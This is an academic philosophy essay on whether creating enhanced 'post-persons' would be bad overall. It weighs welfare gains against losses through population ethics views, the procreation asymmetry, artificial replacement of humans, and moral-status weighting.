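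For the same reason, the Pareto principle doesn't rank outcomes when some individuals gain and others lose. If post-persons benefit and persons lose, neither A nor B1 is better for everyone, and the same goes for A and B2. One outcome may still be better overall than the other, but we need a further principle to compare them, and people disagree about which one to use.

One complication is that the post-persons in B1 and B2 don't exist in A. If existing can't be better for them than never existing, then B1 and B2 are worse for 100 persons and better for nobody, so the Pareto principle would favour A. Persson later argued in *Inclusive Ethics* that never existing can be worse for a merely possible being than having a good life. But Bykvist and Campbell reply in *Persson’s merely possible persons* that his argument has false premises and is invalid.

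In 1939, the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test for some of the cases that the Pareto principle leaves open. A change passes if the people who gain from it could compensate those who lose and still come out ahead. Suppose post-persons can transfer welfare to persons without waste. B2 passes because each post-person could give up 100 units, which would bring every person back to 60 and leave each post-person with 20. B1 fails because its post-persons have only 800 units between them, less than the 1,000 that persons lose.

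The test requires only that post-persons be able to compensate persons, not that they do so. If post-persons kept everything, persons would still have 50 units each, and knowing that they could have been compensated would be little comfort. If post-persons did compensate them, persons would lose nothing and Agar would have no loss to object to. The total would be 6,200 either way, so someone who cared only about the total would have no reason to prefer either outcome, but persons would prefer to be compensated. Someone can therefore agree with Persson that gains may outweigh losses and still think that the losers should get some compensation.

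### Whether an outcome can be bad overall

Agar and Persson disagree about whether the outcome would be bad overall, but both assume that outcomes can be bad overall. Some philosophers doubt this. They accept that an event can be bad for someone, or bad in some particular way, but don't think there is a further question about whether it is simply bad.

Peter Geach, in *Good and Evil* (1956), compared "good" and "bad" with words like "big" and "small". A big flea is still a small animal, so it makes no sense to ask whether it is big without saying what we are comparing it with. Geach thought that something can likewise be good or bad only as a particular kind of thing, such as a knife or a human action. "Event" and "thing" are too empty to set a standard. On this view, we can sensibly ask whether something was bad for Caesar, or whether his killers acted badly, but not whether his murder was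 a bad event.

Judith Jarvis Thomson came to a similar conclusion in *Goodness and Advice* (2001). She argued that everything good is good in some way, such as good for someone, good for making cheese or good to look at, and that nothing is simply good.

In *Utilitarianism and the Virtues* (1985), Philippa Foot questioned the idea of a best state of affairs. She accepted that benevolent people want others' lives to go well and can call an outcome good when it satisfies that wish. But benevolence is only one virtue, and justice limits what we may do out of benevolence. Foot denied that, when justice forbids an action, we can still say its outcome would have been better from a moral point of view.

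John Taurek, in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), imagined having a drug that could save either one man who needed all of it or five people who each needed a fifth. He did not think the deaths of the five would be worse overall than the death of the one. Each outcome would be worse for those who died in it, but Taurek could make no sense of a judgement that wasn't from anyone's point of view.

If these philosophers are right, Agar can't say that creating post-persons would be "a morally bad thing", at least if he is talking about the outcome. Geach's point that "thing" is empty applies to this phrase. Agar could reply that he means a bad act, which Geach would allow, but then he couldn't use the badness of the consequences to explain why the act was bad. He could still claim that persons would be worse off, but nobody in this part of the debate denies that.

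Persson would be no better off, because he could say only that the outcome would be good for post-persons and bad for persons, and not that it might not be bad overall. The dispute would then have to be about something else, such as whether the creators would be treating persons unjustly. Douglas could restate most of his argument in these terms, because he mainly compares reasons for and against creating post-persons. He would have to drop or reinterpret his remark that post-persons' lives would add something of value to the world.

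Geach may be right that "good" needs a standard, but we can provide one. Derek Parfit, in *On What Matters* (2011), suggested that one outcome is better than another, in the relevant sense, if everyone would have more reason to want it from an impartial point of view. This definition lets us ask whether A is better than B2 without supposing that goodness is some mysterious property. A sceptic may object that we could then talk only about reasons and stop talking about good outcomes altogether. Persson could accept this and say instead that Agar hasn't shown that an impartial observer would have more reason to want A.

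Foot's view also allows the question, as long as justice doesn't forbid creating post-persons. A benevolent person who cared about both persons and post-persons could ask which outcome was better for them taken together. If creating post-persons would be unjust, Foot would say there was nothing more to ask. But Agar would need to show that it was unjust without relying on the claim that the outcome was bad.

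Frances Kamm discussed an argument against Taurek in *Morality, Mortality* (1993). Suppose we can save either Alice or both Bob and Carol. It is worse if Bob and Carol both die than if only Bob dies, because Carol is worse off and nobody is better off. It is just as bad if only Bob dies as if only Alice dies. So it is worse if Bob and Carol both die than if only Alice dies. The argument relies only on the Pareto principle and the idea that one person's death is as bad as another's.

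Taurek could deny that Alice's and Bob's deaths are equally bad from no particular point of view, since he didn't understand judgements of this kind. But the argument does show that his position is hard to accept, because most people who care about equality will want to say that the two deaths are equally bad. However, we can't use it to weigh persons against post-persons. If Alice were a person and Bob a post-person, we couldn't assume that their deaths were equally bad. A later section covers how their difference in status affects the comparison.

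### Who has to show what

It still seems reasonable to ask which outcome is better, and Persson's objection doesn't answer this question. He doesn't have to show that post-persons would gain enough to outweigh the loss, because it is Agar who claims that the outcome would be bad. If Agar gives us no reason to expect B1 rather than B2, we have no reason to accept his conclusion. But we have no reason to expect B2 either. Even if B1 doesn't happen, the outcome might be neither better nor worse than A, either because the gains and losses balance or because we can't compare them precisely enough.

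Agar can't avoid this problem by saying that a moderate probability of a very bad outcome is enough. He argues that persons would probably lose, but this doesn't establish how likely the outcome is to be bad overall. Suppose that B1 and B2 are equally likely. Persons are then certain to lose 10 units each, but the expected total is 6,000, the same as in A.

In policy, however, we may want those who propose to expose others to a serious risk to justify it. Douglas mentions a version of the precautionary principle that puts the burden of proof on them. Under this principle, nobody should create post-persons without good evidence that the gains to post-persons would outweigh the losses to persons, and nobody has such evidence at present. Agar might be happy with this, since he mainly wants people not to take the risk. But it is a weaker conclusion than his own, because we can lack evidence that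 an outcome would be good without knowing that it would be bad.

Douglas doesn't think this version of the principle settles much. It may affect how we estimate the risks and benefits of enhancement, but it doesn't tell us how to weigh them against each other. He also describes an opposing liberal presumption that governments should allow a voluntary practice unless it harms others. If Agar is right that persons would lose, this presumption no longer supports allowing the creation of post-persons. But that doesn't establish a presumption against creating them, since most policies that benefit many people harm somebody.

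Douglas's criticism of conclusive reasons applies to anyone who treats a loss as obviously decisive, not just to Fukuyama, Kass and Sandel. Douglas suspects that the best argument against enhancement would be that its harms are likely to outweigh its benefits. If schools, telephones and computers had clearly done far more harm than good, we might be able to say the same of biological enhancement without much further thought. They haven't clearly done so, so opponents of enhancement have to weigh its harms against its benefits, which Douglas says they have yet to do. They could still turn out to be right.

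Agar's argument for the possibility of post-persons makes the weighing harder. In his reply to the commentators, he adds an example to his explanation of why nobody can describe a higher status. If mice really understood why persons outrank them, he says, they would be persons themselves. He then responds to Wasserman, who questioned whether we should defer to post-persons' sincere moral judgements.

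If Agar is right about the mice, we should doubt our ability to judge what post-persons would gain. A mouse that couldn't understand what makes someone a person presumably also couldn't understand much of what makes a person's life go well, such as writing a novel or keeping a promise. It would notice the traps and the laboratories, and it might conclude that the arrival of humans had been a disaster. It could be right, but it wouldn't have reached that conclusion by comparing its own losses with what humans had gained. We would be in a similar position if we tried to decide whether post-persons would have 80 units or 120. We could estimate our own losses fairly well, but we might have very little idea of their gains. This makes it equally hard for Agar and his critics to be confident about whether those gains would be large enough.

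## Whether benefits to beings not yet created count

Agar might say that we don't need to estimate how well off post-persons would be, even if we could. If they are never created, nobody will have missed out on 80 units of welfare, or on 120. Agar describes them as "especially morally needy beings", whose needs would take precedence over ours once they existed. He adds that nobody has an obligation to create them, so we can avoid having to meet their needs by not creating them.

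### What follows from having no obligation

If we had an obligation to create post-persons, we would have to weigh it against the reasons not to harm persons. Agar thinks that without such an obligation, the likely harm to persons is a decisive reason not to create post-persons.

Even if we have no obligation to create a being, the benefits to it can still count in favour of creating it, because people can have reasons to do things that they have no obligation to do. A couple with two children has no obligation to have a third. If they have one, the older children will get less of their parents' time and money, and nothing may fully make up for this. Hardly anyone thinks the couple would be acting wrongly. This may be partly because parents have a right to decide how many children to have. But it may also be because the third child will have a life worth living, which counts in favour of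 having her even though it doesn't oblige anyone to.

Even if no one was obliged to create a person, her welfare counts once she exists. We would not feed a third child less than her brother just because her parents could have stopped at two. Agar accepts this about post-persons, since he thinks their needs would come before ours. But when we are deciding whether to create them, he gives no weight to how good their lives would be with those needs met.

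The fact that post-persons would have needs can't by itself justify not creating them. Every child has needs, which couples could avoid by staying childless, but that is hardly a reason for nobody to have children. Needs make a life go badly when they stay unmet. In outcome B2, where 100 persons drop from 60 units to 50 and 10 post-persons have 120 each, the post-persons presumably have most of what they need. The worry is that meeting their needs leaves persons worse off, and we have already counted that loss.

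Agar could make a better argument by comparing needs with promises. We ought to keep our promises, but we have no reason to make promises just so that we can keep them. Similarly, perhaps we ought to meet the needs of whoever exists but have no reason to create beings just so that we can meet theirs. We also shouldn't make a new promise that would stop us from keeping an earlier one, and Agar could say that we likewise shouldn't create beings whose needs would stop us from meeting those of existing persons. However, the comparison works only if creating a happy life, like making and keeping a promise, adds nothing good to the world. Many people think that a happy life does add something good, so they have no reason to accept the comparison.

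### Making people happy and making happy people

In his first paper about population, from 1967, the philosopher Jan Narveson argued that utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much welfare as possible, commits us to making people happy but not to making happy people. He later recalled this as the paper's main point, and turned it into the well-known slogan that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people.

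The procreation asymmetry is the claim that we are morally required not to create miserable people because they would be miserable, but not required to create happy people because they would be happy. Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, gives two examples that show why this claim is attractive. In each, you can press a button that brings someone into existence without harming or benefiting anyone else. Eve would have 60 years of happiness and no suffering, and Zeke would have 60 years of suffering and no happiness. It is clearly wrong to create Zeke, but it doesn't seem wrong to leave Eve uncreated.

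Pummer explains the asymmetry with a person-affecting view, on which the reasons for and against an act depend entirely on what we could say for or against it from particular individuals' points of view. Zeke will have a complaint if you create him, but Eve can't have one if you don't create her, because she will never exist. Post-persons who never exist would have no complaint either, however good their lives would have been.

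This gives Agar some support, but it doesn't answer Persson's objection. Persson asks whether the outcome would be bad overall, whereas the asymmetry is about what we have to do. Pummer separates these questions and says his view is not about the value of outcomes. We could therefore accept that nobody has to create Eve and still think the world would be better with her in it.

To answer Persson, Agar needs a person-affecting view about outcomes, on which one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. On that view, the gains of post-persons can make B2 better than A only if existing can be better for them than never existing.

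Such a view has some implausible consequences. Pummer compares one billion happy people at a welfare level of 100 with two billion different people at a level of 200. Nobody exists in both outcomes, so on this view the larger, happier population is not better, because it is better for nobody. Pummer also describes a policy of cutting carbon emissions that would be slightly worse for each of the 8 billion people alive now but would make life much better two centuries later. The policy would affect when people met and had children, so after two centuries everyone alive would be someone who would not otherwise have existed. If we carried on as usual, the people alive then would have lives worth living and would owe their existence to our decision, so it is hard to see what complaint they could have. Yet it seems clear that we should adopt the policy. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

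Agar uses climate change as a model for his own argument, which makes the example awkward for him. He could appeal to the harm that emissions do to people who are already alive, but much of the concern about climate change is for people who don't exist yet. He can't share this concern while ignoring post-persons simply because they don't exist yet either.

### Which beings exist whatever we decide

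Some philosophers count only the welfare of those who will exist whatever we decide. On this view, only the 100 persons count, and A is better than B2 because they have 6,000 units in A and 5,000 in B2.

However, this view makes the comparison between two outcomes depend on which other options we have. Suppose that the same ten post-persons would exist in B1, with 80 units of welfare each, and in B2, with 120. If A is also possible, they might not exist at all, so their welfare doesn't count and B1 is as good as B2. If A stops being possible, they will exist whatever we do, and B2 is better. It seems odd that it should not matter whether post-persons have 80 units or 120 just because we could have decided not to create them.

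The forum post *Repugnance and replacement* discusses an approach, taken from the economist Partha Dasgupta, that avoids this result. We first rule out any outcome that is worse than another with the same number of people. From the rest, we pick the one that is best for those who will exist whatever we decide. B1 and B2 each contain 110 individuals, and B2 is better, so we rule out B1. A is better than B2 for the 100 persons, so we should choose A. This is probably the most helpful of these approaches for Agar, since it protects existing persons without ignoring how well off post-persons would be if we created them.

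It still gives no weight to the good lives that post-persons would have, and defenders of the procreation asymmetry disagree about whether such lives give us any reason to create them. Frick (2014), in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, argues that we have no moral reason to create a life just because it would be worth living. If he is right, the rich and fulfilling lives of post-persons would not give us a reason to create them, as Douglas thinks they would.

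Pummer doesn't go as far as Frick. He distinguishes requiring reasons, which make it wrong not to do something unless other considerations count against it, from permitting reasons, which can only help make an act permissible. Suppose you could save a stranger from a falling boulder by putting your legs in its path. The stranger's life gives you a strong requiring reason to do so, but the loss of your legs gives you a permitting reason not to, one that is plausibly strong enough that you may refuse. Pummer thinks the suffering in a new life gives us a requiring reason not to create it, while the happiness in it gives us a permitting reason to create it.

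In B2, the losses to persons would be requiring reasons against creating post-persons, and the post-persons' happiness would be a permitting reason in favour. If such permitting reasons can defeat other people's complaints, and not just the new individual's complaint about her own suffering, then creating post-persons might be permissible but never required. Agar's inference from "nobody has to create them" to "nobody should" would then fail even on a person-affecting view.

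Pummer had earlier rejected the asymmetry altogether. In *Adding Happy People*, he found no successful defence of it and thought we had about as much reason to bring about trillions of happy lives as to prevent trillions of miserable ones.

### Adding lives to the total

The total view is the simplest view that counts new lives in full. On this view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more welfare, so B2 is better than A by 200.

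This view applies to all new lives, not just to those of post-persons or to superb ones. Thornley notes that it implies that adding lives barely worth living can improve a population, which some people find distasteful. If each new life contained one unit of welfare, 1,001 of them would outweigh the persons' loss of 1,000 units. Pummer objects that maximising total welfare would require us to let everyone now alive suffer enormous losses so that the far future contained 10⁴⁰ happy people, even if it would otherwise have contained 10²⁰.

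Critical-level views avoid some of this by subtracting a fixed amount, *c*, from the welfare of each life before adding them up. A new life improves the outcome only if its welfare is above *c*. The subtraction doesn't change the zero point of the welfare scale. In *The structure of critical sets*, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga set zero at a life that is neither better nor worse for the one who lives it than a life without any experiences. A life between zero and *c* is therefore good for the individual, but adding it makes the outcome worse.

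The 100 persons exist in both A and B2, so subtracting *c* for each of them lowers both totals equally. The new lives contribute 10 × (120 − *c*), and persons lose 1,000. These amounts are equal if *c* is 20, which makes B2 exactly as good as A. B2 is better than A if *c* is lower and worse if *c* is higher. B1 is worse than A at any critical level of zero or above, since its post-persons contribute at most 800.

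Agar could therefore defend his verdict on B2 with a critical level above 20. But the level he needs rises with the welfare of post-persons. If post-persons had 170 units each, the level would have to be above 70, which is more than the 60 units each person has in A. Having an ordinary human child would then make the world worse, other things being equal. Agar could hardly accept this, because he is trying to protect ordinary human lives.

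Critical-level views have problems even without post-persons. *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* points out that they can't avoid certain "repugnant and sadistic conclusions". For example, with a critical level of 20, adding 100 people with 10 units each counts as −1,000, whereas adding one person with −50 units counts as −70. It would then be better to create one miserable person than 100 people who were glad to be alive.

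Greaves, in *Population axiology*, explains why it is so hard to find a theory without such results. For several sets of attractive principles, philosophers have proved that no theory can satisfy every principle in the set. Choosing a theory therefore seems to mean choosing which intuition to give up. So Agar's critics need to do more than point out an odd consequence of ignoring new lives, because counting them has odd consequences too.

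### How a neutral addition can cancel a loss

Many people would prefer to say, with Narveson, that adding good lives is neutral, a view John Broome calls the intuition of neutrality. In *Should We Value Population?* (2005), Broome starts with the benefit of staying alive. On one natural account, this is the difference between how good your life will be overall if you go on living and how good it will be if you die now. We can't measure the benefit of being created this way, because someone who is never created has no life to compare.

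Neutrality appears to support Agar's position. If adding post-persons makes the world neither better nor worse, and persons lose by it, the combined result ought to be worse. Broome objects that a loss combined with a neutral addition need not be worse overall.

A defender of neutrality has to say that adding a good life makes the world neither better nor worse, but not exactly as good as before either. Suppose we could create one post-person with either 10 units or 120. If each addition left the world exactly as good as it was, the two resulting worlds would be equally good. But the same individual is far better off in one of them, and nobody is worse off, so that world is better.

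In another possible outcome, C, persons keep their 60 units and the ten post-persons of B2 have only 10 units each. C differs from A only by a neutral addition, so it isn't worse than A. B2 contains the same 110 individuals as C but has a higher total, 6,200 units rather than 6,100. If a unit of welfare matters equally whoever has it, B2 is better than C. So if B2 were worse than A, C would be worse than A too. Since C isn't worse than A, B2 isn't either.

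The persons in B2 have lost 1,000 units, and the neutral addition cancels that loss without making B2 an improvement. If persons had kept their 60 units while post-persons had 120, the outcome would have differed from A only by a neutral addition, and it would have been better than B2. By the same reasoning as before, B2 can't be better than A. On this view B2 is neither better nor worse than A, so both Agar and someone who welcomed B2 would be mistaken.

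A critical range gives the same kind of result. We use every critical level between, say, 10 and 30 instead of just one, and we call an outcome better only if it is better at all of them. B2 is better than A by 100 at a level of 10 and worse by 100 at a level of 30, so the two can't be ranked.

*John Broome, "Weighing Lives"*, a Harvard University report of a talk, calls this sort of neutrality "greedy". Most environmental and social policies affect how many people will exist, so if neutral additions can cancel real losses, there might be almost no policy we could judge good or bad. Broome suggested that this was probably a reason to reject the intuition, though we would then have to account for every future change in population.

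*Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality* (2009) replies that the intuition can be defended if we interpret it correctly. A defender might say that greedy neutrality looks strange only because we imagine that a neutral addition adds zero. If the addition instead makes two outcomes hard to compare, we should expect it to make a combined change hard to compare too. This reply seems reasonable, but it doesn't help Agar, who needs B2 to be worse.

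### Whether never existing can be worse for someone

In *Inclusive Ethics* (2017), Persson claims that never existing can be worse than having a good life for merely possible beings, which never have existed and never will. If he is right, we can count the gains of post-persons even if outcomes can be better only by being better for someone. A would be worse than B2 for ten merely possible post-persons, and we would have to weigh this against the loss to persons.

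Persson's argument has two premises: nothing is intrinsically good or bad for a being that has never existed, and having nothing good or bad is worse for a being than having a life in which things are good overall. He calls both incontestable. *Persson's merely possible persons* first objects to his formulation of the second premise. He compares the fact that nothing is good or bad for a being with the fact that things are good for it overall, but these can't both be true of the same being. Bykvist and Campbell repair the argument by comparing two states of affairs instead, existing with a good life and not existing.

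They still reject the repaired version, because something can be better for a being than an alternative only if both have some value for that being. A day at zero degrees is colder than a day at ten degrees, but the number seven isn't colder than either day, because it has no temperature. Similarly, a state might be neutral for someone, which is a value we can compare with others, or it might have no value for her at all. Persson needs non-existence to be neutral, but he has shown only that it is neither good nor bad.

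Persson also needs there to be merely possible beings for whom non-existence could be neutral. He infers that there are such beings from the fact that some beings may begin to exist in the future. Bykvist and Campbell reply that the pope might have two children one day, but it doesn't follow that there are now, in any sense, two merely possible children of the pope. In conversation with them, Persson compared merely possible beings to abstract properties, which concrete beings "actualize" without being identical to them. But if a post-person wouldn't be identical to the merely possible being that came before her, it is unclear how that being's misfortune could make non-existence worse for *her*.

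Persson supports his conclusion with the case of an infant born without the parts of the brain needed for consciousness. Nothing is good or bad for the infant, but its condition seems worse for it than a good conscious life would be. Persson thinks the same is true of a being that never exists. Unlike such a being, however, the infant has a body and a location, so there is at least something whose condition we can compare.

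Even if this criticism succeeds, Persson can keep his objection to Agar. Bykvist and Campbell argue that a life can be good for someone without being better for her than never existing, and that this can be a reason to create her. Persson replies that such a reason would disappear whenever we ignored it, because if we didn't create her, there would be nobody whose good we had neglected. They answer that the reason is the fact that if we acted, someone would exist with a good life, which is true whether or not we act. The lives of post-persons could thus count in favour of B2 even though nobody in A is worse off for their absence.

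### Creating new beings or converting existing persons

Douglas's suggestion of turning existing persons into post-persons avoids the question of merely possible beings and undermines Agar's premise about obligation. Someone who could become a post-person already exists, so we can't avoid her needs by not creating her, and she may have a complaint if we stop her from improving her life.

But only the improvement in her life counts as a gain. The table shows how much gain each view allows us to weigh against a loss of 1,000 to the other 100 persons.

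| View | Ten new post-persons with 120 units | Ten persons raised from 60 to 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | 1,200 | 600 |
| Critical level of 20 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Critical level of 60 | 600 | 600 |
| Only those who exist anyway count | 0 | 600 |

Whether conversion strengthens the case depends on how we count new lives. On the total view, creating post-persons adds twice as much welfare as converting persons. If we count only those who will exist whatever we do, post-persons' gains count only when they come from converting persons.

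If persons converted into post-persons gained enough to outweigh what the others lost, Agar couldn't dismiss those gains by saying that the people who received them didn't exist yet. This matters because he expects post-persons to emerge from the enhancements he discusses, which are mostly changes to humans.

The gains belong to existing persons only if those persons survive the change. Bykvist and Campbell discuss a case that shows why they might not. Suppose each of us is essentially something with a capacity for consciousness, and an infant without this capacity acquires a working brain. A new individual, whom they call Beth, then comes into existence. Beth may have a good life, but the infant hasn't benefited, because it isn't Beth. Radical enhancement might likewise produce a post-person in someone's body without that person surviving to benefit.

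Enhancement is less likely to end a person's existence if it happens gradually and she keeps her memories, projects and attachments. People survive growing up, which changes their minds enormously. But if a procedure replaced nearly everything about how she thought and what she cared about, it might be reasonable to wonder whether she had survived.

On the total view, the sum is the same whether a person survives the procedure or is replaced by a new being with the same welfare as she would have had. Suppose the numbers measure welfare from the procedure onwards. If ten persons with 60 units each disappear and ten new beings with 120 units each replace them, the net gain is still 600. For someone who counts only those who exist anyway, the ten persons' gain of 600 becomes a loss of 600. Together with the loss of 1,000 to the other 100 persons, this raises the net loss from 400 to 1,600.

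Derek Parfit took a view between these in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection, which can be stronger or weaker, rather than identity. On this view, a person who became a post-person might have some reason to look forward to her future life, but less than if she had stayed more like herself. We would then have to reduce the 600 units by some amount that nobody knows how to calculate.

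### Replacing humans altogether

If it doesn't matter who has the welfare, we might do even better by letting other beings replace us. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that once we can design artificial creatures with significantly better lives than ours and support them more efficiently, we should bring about our own extinction and leave them the world's resources. It assumes that these creatures could be conscious, fall in love, write novels and do everything else that makes human lives valuable. They need not have a higher moral status than we do.

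The total view would support this conclusion, since the same land and energy would produce more welfare. Shiller instead argues from the principle that we should greatly improve the lives of future generations when doing so requires a comparatively small sacrifice from us, even if this changes who will exist. In his view, almost everyone accepts that we shouldn't make future lives much worse for a small benefit to ourselves. Since our choices affect who those future people will be, this must be a rule against choosing less welfare over more, rather than against making particular individuals worse off. He thinks such a rule should also require us to choose more welfare over less.

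Shiller's principle doesn't justify the losses that Agar fears, because it applies only when we would lose comparatively little. Shiller rules out force and suicide, and imagines that each human generation might be smaller than the last, with the final humans living in comfort alongside their artificial successors. He thinks starting from scratch would be easier than improving humans, and human bodies would still need a lot of food and space.

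Someone with a person-affecting view can reply that artificial creatures who are never made have no complaint, but neither do future humans who are never born. The reply therefore removes both the reason for replacement and any reason to continue the human species for the sake of later generations. That leaves the interests of people now alive, many of whom want children and care about what happens after they die. Shiller anticipates the objection that we owe little to future generations and calls it extreme.

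*Repugnance and replacement* describes a much harsher case, in which the 8 billion people now alive die early and never benefit from what replaces them. It compares three possible futures:

- In a human future, 8 billion existing and 1 trillion later humans have 1,000 units each.
- In a future with servants, all these humans have 2,000 units each, and 10 trillion artificial minds serve them with 1 unit each.
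- In a replacement future, existing humans have only 10 units each, no later humans are born, and 11 trillion artificial minds have 10,000 units each.

On the total view, the replacement future is best, with over 100 times as much welfare as the human future. *Repugnance and replacement* notes that many person-affecting views also favour it, including some that compare future humans with the artificial minds that would replace them. If we count only people who are alive now or who will exist whatever we do, we avoid replacement but have to choose the future with servants, because existing humans do best in it. In that future, the 10 trillion minds have lives barely worth living so that humans can have better ones.

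Dasgupta's approach also avoids this. The futures with servants and with replacement contain the same number of individuals, so replacement rules out the future with servants. The human future is then better than replacement for everyone now alive. But if the replacement future contained one more artificial mind, the numbers would differ, nothing would rule out the future with servants, and we would have to choose it.

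## How higher status could change the weight of a benefit

In all the sums so far, a unit of welfare has counted equally whoever has it. In outcome B1, 100 persons drop from 60 units each to 50, losing 1,000 in total, while ten post-persons have 80 each, or 800 in total. Counted equally, the post-persons' welfare is less than the persons' loss. If welfare mattered more when it went to beings of higher moral status, those 800 units might outweigh the persons' loss.

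Philosophers disagree about what moral status does. On an equal-interests view, nobody's welfare gets extra weight, and post-persons would just have more at stake. On a status-weight view, a unit of welfare counts for more in a post-person's life than in a person's. On a protection view, status determines how readily others may sacrifice a being, but not how much a benefit to it matters. On a fair-share view, status determines how much welfare a being ought to have compared with others. Some of these views are compatible, but they have different implications for B1.

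### Equal weight for equal interests

Peter Singer holds that an interest counts the same whoever has it. A slap that hurts a baby may hardly bother a horse, but Singer thinks hitting the horse hard enough to cause the same pain would be just as wrong, other things being equal. David DeGrazia tentatively defends a similar view, the interests model, on which all beings that can feel have equal moral status. *Moral Status* also holds that comparable interests count equally. It allows us to trade off one individual's interests against another's as utilitarians do, but only in some cases.

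We can accept this view without treating everyone alike. In Tom Regan's example, a lifeboat holding four adults and a dog will sink unless one of them goes overboard. Nearly everyone would sacrifice the dog. Regan agreed, but only because the dog would lose less by dying than any of the adults would. If post-persons had longer and richer lives than ours, a rescuer might have the same sort of reason to save a post-person before a person, even if both had the same status.

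The 80 units already include any benefit post-persons get from having richer lives, so the equal-interests view leaves the earlier verdicts unchanged. B1 is still worse than A, the outcome with no post-persons, while B2, where each post-person has 120 units, is still better than A.

Persons might not be much safer on the interests model. Douglas points out that one being can be owed more than another because its interests matter more or because it has more or stronger interests, and the model rules out only the first reason. A hospital might still be right to refuse persons basic treatment so that it could give post-persons something more sophisticated. Enhanced people with no higher status than ours might also be right to exclude us from politics. In *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, Gray (2020) reports that Buchanan compares them to bridge players, who may leave out people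 who can play only Go Fish.

The equal-interests view has trouble explaining why persons are equally protected from one another. If killing is worse the more the victim has to lose, killing a lonely old man should be less wrong than killing a cheerful student. But most people think both have the same right to life. A defender could restrict trade-offs, as *Moral Status* does, but would then have to say whom the restrictions protect. If they protect persons but not rats, something besides the size of interests must explain the difference, and it looks a lot like status.

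### Multiplying welfare by status

Shelly Kagan argues in *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019) that the same amount of welfare matters more when it goes to a being with higher status. He thinks status depends on mental capacities, and he accepts that beings superior to us would count for more than we do.

The simplest way to apply this idea is to multiply each being's welfare by a status weight. If persons have a weight of 1 and post-persons have a weight of *w*, B1 is better than A when 800*w* is more than 1,000, which means *w* must be above 1.25. If *w* is 2, the post-persons in B1 contribute 1,600, and B1's weighted total is 6,600, compared with 6,000 in A.

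| Welfare of each of 10 post-persons | Their total, unweighted | Weight needed to equal persons' loss of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 5 |
| 50 | 500 | 2 |
| 80 (B1) | 800 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 120 (B2) | 1,200 | 0.83 |

A weight can only multiply what a new life already contributes. With a critical level of 20, each post-person in B1 contributes 60 units instead of 80, and the weight has to be above 1.67. If we count only those who will exist whatever we do, post-persons contribute nothing at any weight. Weights also multiply suffering. A post-person with −20 units would count as −40 at a weight of 2, so a botched enhancement that left post-persons miserable would be even worse than it would be without the weight.

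Nobody knows what the weight should be. Even if we agreed that a person's welfare counted ten times as much as a dog's, we couldn't infer that a post-person's would count ten times as much as ours, or even 1.1 times. But the table shows that someone who thinks post-persons would far outrank us, and that status multiplies welfare, can't reject B1 just because persons lose more units than post-persons have.

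Status weights can also favour wasteful transfers to beings who are already better off. If a post-person's benefits have a weight of 2, taking 10 units from a person to give a post-person 6 would be an improvement, because the 6 count as 12. With the same weight, if a person and a post-person both had headaches and there was only one pill, the post-person should get it even if the person's headache was 50% worse. Singer would object that being good at mathematics doesn't make a sufferer's pain worse. Kagan can reply that we already make this sort of judgement when we put a person's pain before a mouse's. But those who give equal weight to equal interests think that judgement is also a mistake, unless the person's pain is greater.

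We also have to decide whether a person's weight stays the same when post-persons arrive. Terrill places moral status on a scale from zero to one and assumes, for the sake of argument, that nothing is above full status. Post-persons would then have full status, and persons would drop to partial status. Terrill isn't discussing how to weight welfare, but if weights worked this way, persons might have a weight of 1 in A and 0.8 in B1, where post-persons have 1. The ratio between the weights in B1 is still 1.25, which made B1 exactly as good as A when persons kept a weight of 1. But B1 is now worse than A, with a weighted total of only 4,800, because persons' remaining 50 units each count for less.

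It is hard to believe that a person's toothache would become less bad because someone cleverer had been born. The value of relieving a toothache presumably doesn't depend on rank, even if protection from sacrifice perhaps does, as Agar thinks. It makes more sense to keep the weight of a person's benefits at 1 in every outcome.

### Counting the same capacity twice

A new mental capacity might let post-persons enjoy things that persons can't, giving them 80 units of welfare where persons in A have 60. If the same capacity also raises their status weight, we count the capacity once when we measure their welfare and again when we multiply that welfare by the weight.

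Suppose we give post-persons a weight of 80/60, or about 1.33, simply because they can enjoy a third more welfare. Their 800 units then count as 1,067, and B1 becomes better than A, but only because we have used the same ratio twice.

One fact can still matter in two ways. If a violinist loses a finger, her skill makes the accident worse both for her and for her audiences, and we can rightly count both losses. Similarly, the capacity for practical reason might improve someone's life by making achievements possible, and also entitle her to a kind of respect that doesn't depend on how well her life goes. A defender of status weights needs a second reason like this. The fact that post-persons would enjoy more can't be that reason, because we have already counted it in the size of their benefit.

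Rethink Priorities' *Comparisons of capacity for welfare and moral status across species* treats capacity for welfare and moral status as separate factors when discussing how to compare help for humans, chickens, fish and other animals. The distinction is easy to miss in ordinary examples. In Agar's burning building example, a rescuer should save a person before a cat. But the person probably has much more to lose by dying, so the example doesn't show that her welfare has extra weight.

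To test for a status weight, we need benefits of the same size. Suppose a person and a cat have equally painful toothaches that will last equally long and have no further effects. If relieving the person's toothache matters more, status has some weight of its own. If it doesn't, larger interests may be enough to explain the burning building case. It is hard to be confident about this, partly because a real person with a toothache also worries about the dentist and misses work, and we can't easily judge her pain separately from these effects.

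### When a person's status rises

Status weights create another problem if existing persons become post-persons. Suppose ten persons rise from 60 units to 80 and gain a weight of 2, while 100 others lose 10 units each, as before.

We could weight the gain. Each of the ten gains 20 units, which count as 40, so together they gain 400, which is 600 less than the others lose. Alternatively, we could weight each person's level of welfare before and after the change. Each of the ten then goes from 60 × 1 = 60 to 80 × 2 = 160, a rise of 100, so together they gain 1,000, which equals the others' loss.

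| Change in each of ten persons | Weighting the gain | Weighting the levels |
|---|---|---|
| From 60 to 80, weight rises to 2 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Stays at 60, weight rises to 2 | 0 | 600 |
| From 60 to 40, weight rises to 2 | −400 | 200 |

Weighting levels of welfare has strange results. If ten people acquired a higher status and their lives went no better, the outcome would improve by 600. It would improve by 200 even if their lives got considerably worse. Someone might reply that a higher status is good for them because it protects them from sacrifice. But then their welfare has risen, and we should have included that gain in the figures before applying any weight.

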